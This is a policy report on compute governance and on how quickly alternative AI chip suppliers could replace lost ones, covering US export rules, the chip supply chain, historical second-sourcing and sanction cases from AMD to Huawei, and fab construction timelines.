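# How Quickly Alternative Chip Suppliers Could Undermine or Rescue Compute Governance

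## How AI chips are made and what compute governance controls

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it runs on ("compute" means computing power). Its two branches are export controls and oversight. Export controls deny chips, or the machines and parts for making them, to particular countries and companies. The United States has applied them to China on a large scale since October 2022. Oversight lets developers keep their chips but monitors what they do with them. A law can require anyone who trains a model using more than a set amount of compute to report the training or apply for a licence. Cloud companies may have to identify their customers, and regulators may check that registered chips are where their owners say they are.

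Both branches work only while few companies can make the chips. A country that loses one maker escapes the export control if it finds another, and a data centre largely escapes oversight if its chips come from a maker that keeps no records for regulators. Compute governance therefore depends heavily on alternative suppliers, meaning any maker that could replace one a buyer has lost, and on how long they take to start production. China's own chip industry is an alternative supplier that would weaken compute governance. But most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, and if a war or blockade stopped production there, compute governance would need factories in allied countries to take over.

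### One chip from design to server

Blackwell is a recent generation of AI processors from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes it as two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory joined in a single package. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and logic dies do the arithmetic.

Nvidia designs the chip in the United States. The American company AMD sells rival chips, Google and Amazon design processors for their own data centres, and Huawei is the leading designer in China. All of them need specialised design software, most of which comes from a few American firms such as Cadence. Nvidia has no factory for its processors, so it sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. TSMC of Taiwan is the foundry for Blackwell.

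TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers in layers. The printing machines use either deep ultraviolet light (DUV) or the newer extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which draws finer patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, has none, so it makes fine patterns by passing the wafer through DUV machines several times.

Some dies always fail, and the share that works is the yield. Defects occur roughly at random, so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially with its area. With *D* defects per square centimetre, a die of *A* square centimetres is free of defects with a probability of about *e*^(−*DA*). According to Epoch AI, Huawei, which relies on an immature process, went from two logic dies of about 665 mm² each in its 2025 chip to two of about 400 mm² in its 2026 chip, probably to raise yield. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square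 centimetre, the change would raise the share of good dies from about 26% to about 45%.

The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in AI chips comes from other suppliers. It consists of memory dies stacked vertically and placed beside the processor to feed it data very fast. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the business, and CXMT and the smaller XMC have begun production in China. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* points out that AI chips often sit idle waiting for data, so a chip with fast arithmetic but poor memory performs well below its specifications.

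Advanced packaging then joins the processor dies and memory stacks on a base called an interposer, whose thousands of tiny wires connect them so densely that they act as a single chip. TSMC does this too, with a process it calls CoWoS. Contract manufacturers build the packages into servers and racks, and the biggest of these manufacturers are Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 packages. Huawei, whose chips are weaker, links 384 across 16 racks.

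Epoch AI assumes that going from a new wafer to a finished chip takes five months in factories that already run well. A chip needs every one of these stages, so the scarcest input limits the output of the whole chain. A country that has replaced four stages out of five still cannot make its own chips, and the stage that takes longest to replace determines when it can.

Huawei and Nvidia chips differ so much that counting them together requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the rated throughput of one Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. Dividing a chip's TPP by that figure and multiplying by the number of chips gives the total in H100e. The 5.9 million chips Epoch AI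 expects from Nvidia in 2026 come to 23 million H100e.

H100e measures only arithmetic speed, not memory bandwidth or software. Huawei's best chip of 2026 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but roughly equal memory bandwidth. Epoch AI judges Huawei to be far behind in software, so Huawei's chips probably deliver less in practice than their rating implies.

### Why a concentrated supply chain matters

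*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for compute governance. Training a leading model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are hard to control because they are easy to copy. Compute is easier to control because of four properties. Large installations are detectable, since they need thousands of chips and a lot of power. Chips are excludable, because physical objects can be withheld from people. They are also quantifiable, and they come from a highly concentrated supply chain.

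The first three properties belong to the hardware itself, so Chinese-made chips have them as much as American-designed ones. For example, a large data centre in Inner Mongolia draws power from the grid whoever made its processors. The fourth describes the market, and it determines who can use the second, because only chip suppliers can withhold chips.

The paper's market shares are now historical. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract business for the finest chips, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most AI runs on). Sastry and colleagues added that these facts could change. Among the risks of compute governance they listed "decoupling", in which controls give their targets a reason to build their own supply chain.

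More recent statements suggest that the concentration has loosened in some places and held in others. Chinese firms now design AI chips, fabricate them and make some HBM, though in small amounts and a few generations behind. Epoch AI does not expect China's efforts to build its own advanced lithography machines to succeed until after 2030. The Washington think tank CSIS (2025) named the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as holders of key chokepoints, and concluded that the United States could achieve only a limited amount alone. In November 2025, McGuire (2025), a former White House and State Department official, still told a House subcommittee that controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced chips were among the most powerful tools the United States had in its competition with China.

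Export controls rely directly on the concentration of suppliers. One government can block sales of a product by itself if the only seller is under its jurisdiction. If there are three sellers in three countries, all three governments must agree to block sales, and export controls can't cut off a product that has a seller inside the target country.

Oversight also relies on the industry being concentrated, though less obviously. Sastry and colleagues proposed an international registry of AI chips, among other measures. Such a registry is cheap to run if a handful of firms make all the chips and report each sale, but it covers only the chips of firms that take part. Reporting by cloud companies also depends on concentration. In 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google owned most of the data centres outside China that could train large models, so a regulator could cover most of the field through those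 three companies. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, took this approach by requiring companies to report large clusters.

### The US rules in force

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the American export rules. Its foreign direct product rule extends US law to products made abroad with American technology, software or tools if they are headed for a listed destination or company. Memory stacked in South Korea on American equipment can therefore need an American licence before it is shipped to Shanghai.

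BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the idea further for chipmaking machines. BIS reasoned that American tools are so common in chip factories that almost any chip has passed through one, so for sales to certain Chinese firms, any chip inside a foreign machine now counts as a warning sign that US law applies. The rule exempts listed countries that can control such machines themselves. By then, Washington had negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their tool controls with its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

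The basic licence requirement for chips dates from October 2022, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote it a year later. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists the thresholds. The main one is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, about a third of an H100's. The biggest change in 2026 was to how BIS treats licence applications. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse applications for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic rating as the H100 and better memory.

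Three further rules deal with ways around the chip control. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is aimed at Chinese designers who order chips from foreign foundries. A licence requirement from November 2023 covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS reaffirmed it in May 2026 after some confusion in the industry. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing time over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy in China. The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November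 2026, limits such rentals, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its terms.

In the table, "China" means China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, except in the first row, where the case-by-case review applies only to China and Macau.

| Stage cut | In force since | What the rule requires | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
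| Chips sold to China | October 2022; review policy changed 15 January 2026 | A licence. BIS decides case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s, and presumes denial above that | BIS |
| Chips that Chinese firms use abroad | November 2023 for subsidiaries; 19 November 2026 for remote access | A licence, including for chips headed to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered firms more than 12 million TPP | Crowell & Moring; Morrison Foerster |
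| Chips that foundries make to order | 16 January 2025; tightened 19 November 2026 | Foundries and packaging firms must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip, unless the designer has approval or a permitted route rebuts the presumption | BIS; Morrison Foerster |
| Chipmaking tools | October 2022; extended October 2023 and December 2024 | A licence for listed machines, including many that foreign firms make with US technology | BIS |
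| Inputs for Chinese toolmakers | Revised December 2024 | A licence for listed items that a Chinese-headquartered firm will use to develop or produce chipmaking equipment | BIS |
| HBM | 2 December 2024, with compliance from 31 December | A licence for separate stacks with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre, a limit that every stack then in production exceeded | BIS |

The remote-access limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The HBM rule applies only to loose stacks. Once a stack is packaged with a processor, the chip rules apply to the whole package. BIS said it imposed the HBM rule because Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM and it wanted to slow China's attempts to make such chips at home. The tool rules have the same purpose. Half of the rules in the table are therefore meant to lengthen the time China needs to replace the products covered by the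 other half. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes a bill now before Congress that would add to these restrictions by barring ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China.

### Three ways to time a replacement

The question of how long it would take to replace the supplier can be interpreted in at least three ways, and people who disagree about the date often interpret it differently.

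Time to first output runs from the cut-off until a replacement supplier delivers its first working chips. Time to useful volume runs from the cut-off until it delivers enough chips for a stated purpose, such as one large training run. Time to parity runs from the cut-off until the replacement's output matches what the lost supplier would have been delivering by then.

First output, useful volume and parity can be years apart, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the lost supplier was delivering 100,000 H100e a month at the cut-off and would have doubled its output every year. The replacement delivers its first 5,000 H100e in month 18 and then doubles its monthly output every six months, which is fast. If the stated purpose is a training cluster of 100,000 H100e, useful volume arrives in month 28. The replacement matches what the lost supplier would have been delivering only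 in month 88, more than seven years after the cut-off. If the lost supplier's output had stayed flat, the replacement would have caught up in month 44, so the lost supplier's assumed growth accounts for half of the wait for parity.

The three durations depend on different things. The time to first output depends mostly on getting a complete set of equipment and a design that works on it, and a company can announce this milestone after making only a few wafers. The time to useful volume depends on yield, on how many wafers a factory can start each month, and on what the chips are for. A military user who needs 1,000 chips may have enough years before a company that wants to train a leading model. The time to parity also depends on how quickly the leading chips improve. Epoch AI expects Huawei's first chip with roughly the peak performance of Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the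 B200 appeared, and by then Nvidia will have newer chips.

### Two cut-offs and two kinds of rescue

The first cut-off is China's loss of foreign supply. It has come in steps since the first Trump administration restricted Huawei, and it is still incomplete because of the H200 policy and a fair amount of smuggling, so it is unclear what date to measure China's progress from. China's replacement of that supply also looks quicker than it is, for two reasons. First, some of the work predates the cut-off, because a 2014 policy, adopted long before the main controls, set the goal of a world-leading chip industry by 2030. Second, Chinese firms built up stocks of foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that they stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 rule took effect, and a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and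 SK Hynix. A good part of what was counted as Chinese output in 2025 therefore came from stockpiles of foreign parts.

The second cut-off, the allied world's loss of Taiwan, has not happened. It would probably be sudden, and the allies would lose leading-edge fabrication, much of the advanced packaging and a lot of server assembly at once. They would keep the chip designs, ASML's machines and South Korea's memory. Export rules on equipment, China's main handicap, would not stop the allies from buying it, but they would struggle to build and staff factories quickly enough. They would also need second sources, which are other manufacturers of the same or an interchangeable chip, and might have to set them up without help from TSMC, whose engineers know how to make the chip.

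The faster China replaces foreign chips with its own, the less export controls achieve. But quickly replacing Taiwan's factories with allied ones would preserve more of the compute governance regime, because the chips would still come from companies that answer to governments willing to enforce it.

"Rescue" can mean that allied output replaces lost output, measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) per month. It can also mean that new suppliers follow the same rules as the old ones: they refuse the same customers, report to the same registries, and answer to a government that will punish breaches. A foundry in a country with no interest in American export policy could replace the lost output without following those rules, and data centres would again fill up with chips that no regulator had a record of. A small foundry under strict controls could follow the rules but produce too few chips, which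 would give buyers a strong reason to look for a supplier with looser rules.

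## How long replacing a chip supplier has taken in the past

In 1982 Intel gave AMD the design of its 8086 processor and showed AMD how to make it. A few years later Intel refused to do the same for the 386, and AMD had to reverse-engineer the chip to make its own version. The companies and the type of product were the same both times, so comparing the two cases gives a rough idea of how much time the design owner's help saves.

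### The 8086, with Intel's help

Commercial chip buyers copied the US military's practice of requiring a second source for the same part. Jack Carsten, who once ran Intel's components business, described its origins in the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Sole Source Decision Oral History Panel* (2008). In the mid-1960s most chips went into military equipment, and the military had rights to the patents involved, so it could ask several firms to make the same chip. A second source was useful because early chips were unreliable and neither buyers nor makers could forecast quantities well. Computer makers such as IBM and Honeywell adopted the practice in the 1970s. According to Carsten, sellers tried to get rivals to announce that they would make a chip, and then to ensure that they never shipped any.

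Intel had trouble finding a second source that could deliver the 8086, which came out in 1978. Mostek, a Texas company, agreed in about 1979 but backed out late in 1980 to make a competing Motorola processor, complaining that Intel had never given it any help. Siemens of Germany and Fujitsu of Japan also signed up, but Carsten recalled that neither could build the chip even with Intel's help.

Intel's need for a second source became urgent once IBM had chosen the 8088, a cheaper variant of the 8086, for its first personal computer. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Intel was eager for a partner because computer makers, notably IBM, did not want to depend on one source. Intel veterans disagree about when IBM demanded a second source. Carsten remembered IBM's purchasing department refusing to let the computer go into production without an American one. Dave House, who took over the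 microprocessor business in 1983, remembered the demand coming only after the computer had succeeded. The dates fit House's version better, because IBM launched the computer in August 1981 and Intel and AMD did not sign their agreement until February 1982.

*Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (Werdegar, 1994), the California Supreme Court's opinion in the two companies' later dispute, describes the terms of their agreement. The agreement ran for ten years. Either company could become a second source for products that the other offered, in return for a royalty. Each company was supposed to earn those rights by offering products of its own, at an exchange rate based on the size and complexity of the chips. AMD could also buy the 8086 and some other parts for cash at the start.

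For each product, AMD would receive a "Manufacturing Package". In an earlier ruling reproduced in FindLaw's *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corporation*, the judges called this a "how-to-kit" of technical data. The judge in a related lawsuit wrote that the most useful thing such a transfer could include was a magnetic tape holding the chip's detailed design (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law Following "ICE" Module of Trial*, 1994). The second source could use the tape to produce masks, the stencils that carry a circuit pattern onto the wafer, and so make a compatible chip quickly and without much difficulty.

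Tom Dunlap, Intel's former general counsel, recalled that the 8086 transfer worked from the start. He said AMD paid, Intel transferred the product, and AMD became the second source, all before the two companies amended their agreement in February 1984. AMD therefore took less than two years to become a second source, and probably much less. It was well prepared because it already had factories and had made earlier Intel processors.

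Intel helped AMD because it wanted the 8086 family to become the industry standard, and computer makers would adopt the family more readily if two companies sold it. Intel was content with a smaller share of a much larger market. But the exchange part of the deal went badly. Carsten thought the formula gave AMD a reason to design the largest and most complicated chips it could, which Intel did not want. By 1984 AMD had earned no points, and Intel had to lend it some so that it could make the 80186 and 80286.

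### The 386, without it

The 386 reached its first customers in October 1985 and went into volume production in mid-1986. It could run all the software written for Intel's earlier chips and address far more memory, and House was sure from the beginning that it would sell. Intel's managers did not think customers needed the reassurance of a second source, and each 386 that AMD sold would be a sale lost to Intel.

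According to the findings that Werdegar relied on, Intel decided in mid-1984 to accept no more AMD products, although exchanging products was AMD's only way to earn rights to the 386. Intel kept the decision secret so that AMD would not join a competitor. *AMD Awarded 386 Rights, $15 Million Damages* (Slater, 1992) printed some of the internal memos. In one, House noted that Intel was in no hurry for a second source because "everyone assumes AMD will be one". According to another, a public sole-source policy would limit the market for the chip. Intel later reassured customers by making the 386 in two of its own factories.

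AMD had realized by mid-1985 that Intel would not take its products. The arbitrator in their dispute thought AMD should have started reverse engineering the 386 (taking the chip apart to reconstruct its design) as soon as it went on sale in July 1986. According to WikiChip's *AMD Am386*, AMD started in 1988. The work took about eighteen months, and AMD had working chips by the end of 1989. Litigation then delayed the launch until March 1991, although according to the ruling on FindLaw, AMD began introducing the chip in late 1990.

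AMD launched its version of the 386 four years and eight months after Intel began selling the original. It took about two years to start, spent a year and a half on engineering, and then had a working chip for a year and a quarter before launching it. Most of the delay was therefore managerial or legal. The arbitrator blamed AMD's "inertia" and wrote that he would otherwise have awarded it at least $268 million. The technical job was also small by present standards, since the 386 had 275,000 transistors and an H100 has 80 billion.

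AMD also had some help from Intel. A 1976 agreement gave it a licence to Intel's patents, and AMD claimed the agreement also let it use Intel's microcode, a small program stored inside the processor. Slater (1993), in *Multivendor 386/486 Market Burgeoning*, notes that AMD's 386 followed Intel's logic design and used its microcode, so AMD could easily promise compatibility. Firms without such rights had a harder time.

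Once AMD could sell the chip, its shipments grew quickly. Shortly before the launch, an analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AMD to Roll Out Its Clone of Intel 386 Chip Next Week* thought 10% of the market was a realistic goal. Slater (1992) reported in an editorial that AMD shipped over two million in 1991, half of them in the fourth quarter, and over two million more in the first quarter of 1992. That was about 40% of the market within a year of launch, and Slater thought it must be the fastest increase in production the microprocessor business had seen. AMD had its own factories, it offered faster versions than Intel did, and Intel was failing to meet demand, especially in Asia.

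By the time AMD had replaced the product Intel denied it, Intel was a generation ahead, having introduced the 486 in 1989. AMD took most of the 386 market, but Slater found that Intel made up the loss several times over on 486 chips. AMD's 386 sold for well under $100 and most versions of the 486 for several hundred, and Intel reported its best results ever in 1991. AMD planned to sell its own 486 in late 1992, but a jury ruled that it had no right to Intel's microcode. AMD had to write its own, which pushed the expected date to mid-1993.

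### Why a design now fits only one factory

Intel could hand over a tape in 1982 because it owned both the design and the manufacturing process. Today a company such as Apple or Nvidia owns the design, and the foundry owns the process. The foundry gives each customer a process design kit, a set of rules and models for how its transistors and wires behave. Engineers assemble the chip from small standard circuits sized for that process and adjust the layout until every signal arrives on time. They also need new memory cells and new circuits for sending data off the chip whenever the process changes.

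A company that moves a chip to a second foundry can reuse the written description of what the chip's logic does. It must redo nearly all the later design work, buy a new set of masks and test the result, which usually takes a year or more. Production of the first saleable wafers starts after that and takes months.

Apple paid for this work twice with the A9, the processor in the iPhone 6s, which went on sale in September 2015. Samsung made one version on its 14-nanometre process and TSMC the other on its 16-nanometre process. These process names no longer correspond to any physical dimension. The analysis firm Chipworks found that Samsung's die measured about 96 square millimetres and TSMC's about 104.5. Apple said that battery life in ordinary use differed by 2–3%.

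Samsung and TSMC both made Apple's A9 processor, so if one had stopped, time to first output from the other would have been zero. Reaching parity would have taken longer, because the remaining foundry would have had to find room for the other's orders. Apple gave its next processor, the A10, to TSMC alone. Nvidia used both foundries in 2020, but TSMC made its A100 data-centre processor and Samsung made its gaming processors, so neither foundry could have covered for the other.

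The kind of help given in 1982 is therefore harder to provide. A designer that loses its foundry can give a new one its chip's logic design, but not the old foundry's manufacturing process, which the designer never had.

### India and China lose American computers

When a state cuts off supply, the buyer can't reopen the deal by paying more, and it usually starts further behind than AMD did. In an early case in the late 1980s, the United States refused to sell India the Cray X-MP supercomputer it wanted for scientific research, out of concern about weapons work, and allowed only a smaller model for weather forecasting. The Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988 and gave it three years to build a machine. C-DAC unveiled the PARAM 8000 in 1991.

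India met its deadline, or nearly, by building its own computer with foreign chips. The PARAM 8000 linked many small processors from Inmos, a British firm, so they could work on parts of a problem at the same time. C-DAC contributed the system and its software, so the PARAM 8000 is not evidence that sanctioned countries learn to make their own chips.

China's Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer is the better known example. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put several Chinese supercomputing centres on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Intel could no longer supply accelerator chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. Sixteen months later, in June 2016, TaihuLight replaced Tianhe-2 as the fastest, with 40,960 Chinese-designed processors and almost three times its score on the standard benchmark.

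Sixteen months is too short a time to design a processor and build a machine of that size around it. Chinese engineers had been developing the Sunway line since the mid-2000s, and a Sunway supercomputer was already running in 2011, so most of the work came before the ban. TaihuLight was also weaker than its ranking suggests. On a second benchmark, which depends more on moving data to and from memory, it managed 0.37 petaflops to Tianhe-2's 0.58. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.)

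The closest to a direct replacement for the missing Intel parts was the Matrix-2000, an accelerator from the Chinese military university that had built Tianhe-2. The upgraded Tianhe-2 appeared in the world rankings in June 2018, forty months after the Entity List decision. The other, better-known project that responded to the same ban was already nearly ready when the ban came.

### Japanese chemicals and an unfinished memory factory

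In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea. Two of them were hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to etch and clean wafers, and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern. Korean companies already made less pure hydrogen fluoride, and LG Display switched to domestic supply within about three months. In 2020 the Korean firm SK Materials started mass production of the very pure hydrogen fluoride gas that chip factories use.

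Photoresist for EUV machines took longer. A photoresist from the Korean company Dongjin Semichem passed Samsung's tests at the end of 2021, about two and a half years after the restrictions began, and South Korea went on buying most of its photoresist from Japan. Chip production never stopped, but that is weak evidence of how well South Korea would have coped with a real cut-off, because Japan only required licences, began granting them within weeks, and lifted the restrictions in March 2023.

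Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese company, had no such breathing space. It had built a multibillion-dollar factory to make DRAM, the working memory of computers. Its process came from a partnership with UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, and Micron accused both of using its trade secrets. In October 2018, with the factory about to start production, the Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List. Engineers from the American toolmakers left the site, UMC suspended its work, and the planned mass production did not happen. A US judge acquitted Jinhua of the trade-secret charges in February 2024.

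Jinhua had a building, money and many of the machines, but people who know the machines well must spend months adjusting a new production line, and many of those people work for the toolmakers. TaihuLight's designers didn't face this problem in 2015, because Chinese foundries could then buy foreign tools and service freely.

### Huawei between 2020 and 2023

Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer when it lost access. The US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could still make its chips. In May 2020, the department extended its foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed. TSMC immediately stopped accepting Huawei's orders and made its last shipments by 14 September 2020. Huawei stockpiled chips during those four months. It later had to sell phones with Qualcomm processors that lacked 5G, and it sold its budget brand, Honor.

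Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, just under three years after TSMC's last shipments to Huawei, without announcing who had made the phone's processor. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, identified the processor as the Kirin 9000S, made by SMIC on a 7-nanometre-class process. Huawei went on to sell millions of these phones, so the replacement was useful for a phone maker.

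SMIC could already make 7-nanometre-class chips. TechInsights had found one in a bitcoin-mining machine, which its maker said first shipped in July 2021, ten months after the cut-off. Mining chips are small and consist of one simple circuit repeated many times, so a factory with a high defect rate can still make them. A phone processor several times larger is much harder to make, and a 665-square-millimetre AI die is harder still. The two years between the mining chip and the phone give a fair idea of how long it takes to get from first output to useful volume.

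SMIC was unusually well prepared. It had hired Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research manager, in 2017 and had been making 14-nanometre chips since 2019. It also kept access to most foreign machines, because when the United States put it on the Entity List in December 2020, the restrictions focused on equipment needed only for the most advanced processes. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that ASML's NXT:1980 DUV machine can print 7-nanometre-class logic and that China could still import it in 2025.

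SMIC made the Kirin 9000S on a 7-nanometre process, which was less advanced than the 5-nanometre process TSMC used for the last processor it supplied to Huawei, in 2020. TSMC had been mass-producing 7-nanometre chips since 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind when the Mate 60 Pro came out in 2023.

### The bank of TSMC-made dies

Huawei regained access to TSMC's manufacturing for its Ascend AI processors. Patel and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls.

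A foundry doesn't normally know where the dies it makes will end up. Huawei could not order in its own name, but another company could submit the design and take delivery. Press reports in October 2024 named the company as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining firm Bitmain. This came to light when TechInsights opened Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying the customer. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, and the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025. A due diligence rule for foundries from the same month addresses this kind of order.

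Before any packaging losses, Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies was large enough to supply every Ascend chip it shipped in 2024 and was forecast to ship in 2025. The 910B uses one of these dies, and the 910C uses two. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 units in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those figures imply between 0.5 and 0.8 million dies for 2024 and about 1.5 million for 2025, or 2.0 to 2.3 million altogether. Some of the dies Huawei used came from SMIC, but the number can't be worked out from shipments alone.

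The 2.9 million dies in the bank would make up to 1.45 million 910Cs. Each 910C has a total processing performance of about 12,000, so together they would provide up to about 1.1 million H100e. That is more than the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

Huawei's output in these years is therefore weak evidence of how quickly China replaced TSMC, but it shows how much a single gap in enforcement can add to production. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei would have produced much less without its stockpile, which in September 2025 they expected to run out within nine months. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up its stock of foreign parts during 2026.

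The bank covered the interval, which gave SMIC more time to improve its process. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity to stop limiting Ascend production by the end of 2025, more than five years after TSMC's last legal shipments to Huawei, with memory then becoming the limit. They say SMIC has spare capacity because China never lost TSMC completely. TSMC can still legally make processors for Oppo and Xiaomi, two Chinese phone makers, so SMIC doesn't have to. They also believe that Huawei still gets networking chips and a 5-nanometre data-centre processor from TSMC through shell companies. If they are right, the cut-off used as the starting point for measuring Huawei's recovery is still only partial.

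### The cases side by side

The times in the table run from the cut-off or, if the owner helped, from the agreement. "Useful volume" means a volume useful for the purpose named in each row.

| Case | Time to first output | Time to useful volume | Prepared beforehand | Foreign tools and parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD makes the 8086 with Intel's help, from February 1982 | Under 2 years, probably much less | Probably under 2 years, as a second source for computer makers | Factories and experience with earlier Intel chips | Available |
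| Apple's A9 from two foundries, September 2015 | None, as both produced at launch | None for half of the supply or so; longer for all of it | Two complete designs | Available |
| AMD copies the 386, from July 1986 | 3½ years to working chips; 4 years 8 months to launch | About 5½ years, for 40% of the market | Factories, a patent licence and Intel's microcode | Available |
| India after the Cray refusal, late 1980s | About 3 to 4 years | The same, for a few research machines | Very little | Foreign processors available |
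| China after the ban on Intel accelerators, February 2015 | 16 months (TaihuLight); 40 months (Matrix-2000) | The same, for one supercomputer each | Sunway processors since the mid-2000s | Available |
| Fujian Jinhua, October 2018 | No commercial output as planned | Not reached | A nearly finished factory | Toolmakers and UMC withdrew |
| South Korea and hydrogen fluoride, July 2019 | About 3 months, for displays | About a year, for chip factories | Domestic makers of less pure grades | Available; Japan still granted licences |
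| Huawei's phone processor, September 2020 | 10 months (mining chip); 35 months (phone) | 3 to 4 years, for millions of phones | SMIC's 14-nanometre process and work on the next | Mostly available; tighter from October 2022 |
| Huawei's AI processors, September 2020 | Unclear, since TSMC and SMIC dies went into the same products | Over 5 years without TSMC's dies | An existing design; the TSMC bank came later | Partly available |

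Every replacement that took less than eighteen months relied on something nearly complete when the cut-off came. The others took about two and a half to five and a half years, even where the technical work was short. Foreign tools or parts remained available in every successful case.

The list overrepresents successes, however, because failed replacements leave fewer records. China had reason to advertise TaihuLight, and Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro while the US commerce secretary was visiting China, but a company can give up on a chip without announcing it. Intel's executives mentioned their rivals' failures only in passing and had some reason to enjoy doing so, but their accounts help correct this bias. Of the four companies they said had agreed to make the 8086, only AMD delivered. IBM failed to build a better version of the 80286 in Virginia, despite having a licence and access to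 Intel's technical details.

Copying Intel's 386 processor was no safer. Chips and Technologies, an American company, announced its own version in the autumn of 1991, and Slater records that Intel sued it the following March. Within months, Chips and Technologies had cancelled one of its chips and stopped promoting the other, just as they approached production. Cyrix did better, partly because a court held that its foundries' patent agreements with Intel protected it. China has also had expensive failures. Hongxin, a foundry in Wuhan, planned to spend about $20 billion on a factory for advanced chips, but ran out of money in 2020 and closed in 2021 without entering production.

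Leaving out failed attempts to replace a supplier makes replacement look faster than it is. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They can't record a survival time for those patients, but leaving them out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. A figure of three to five years is best read as how long replacement takes for companies that succeed. These cases are too few and too unevenly recorded to estimate the chance that a given attempt will succeed.

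The small number of recorded failures weakens the evidence about foreign tools most of all. Jinhua is the only company in the table whose toolmakers withdrew, and the only one that failed outright, which fits the idea that tools are decisive. But UMC stopped supplying its process in the same weeks, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from losing the toolmakers' engineers and how much from losing the partner that knew the process.

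## Building a chip factory and raising its output

TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020, began building it in April 2021 and reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024. It already ran the same manufacturing process in Taiwan and could buy any machine it needed. A chip factory, or fab, can therefore take three and a half years to build and start up even when no government is trying to prevent it. An alternative supplier that needs new capacity has to go through the same steps, and export controls lengthen some of them.

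### Permits, buildings and clean rooms

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that a modern fab uses around five million gallons (19 million litres) of water a day and can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes. Its site must supply both and have still ground, because vibration ruins chips during production.

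Permits for a large American fab can take 12 to 18 months, mostly because of clean-air rules, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. Full federal environmental reviews filed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years, according to VerWey, who warned that government subsidies could trigger such reviews, but Congress exempted most subsidised fabs in 2024. Companies can also do much of the paperwork in advance. TSMC began work on its third Arizona fab in April 2025, within hours of getting the permit, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*.

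The building's main purpose is to hold a clean room, a hall with filtered air where the machines stand. Semiconductor Digest describes one of 40,000 square metres with 2,000 machines, each needing about 50 connections for gases, water, power and exhaust, or roughly 100,000 in total. Few American contractors have fitted out such a room. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which builds fabs, told the magazine's audience that an American fab takes 38 months from permitting and design until wafer production can start, that a European one takes 34, and that a very large fab in Taiwan had taken about 20.

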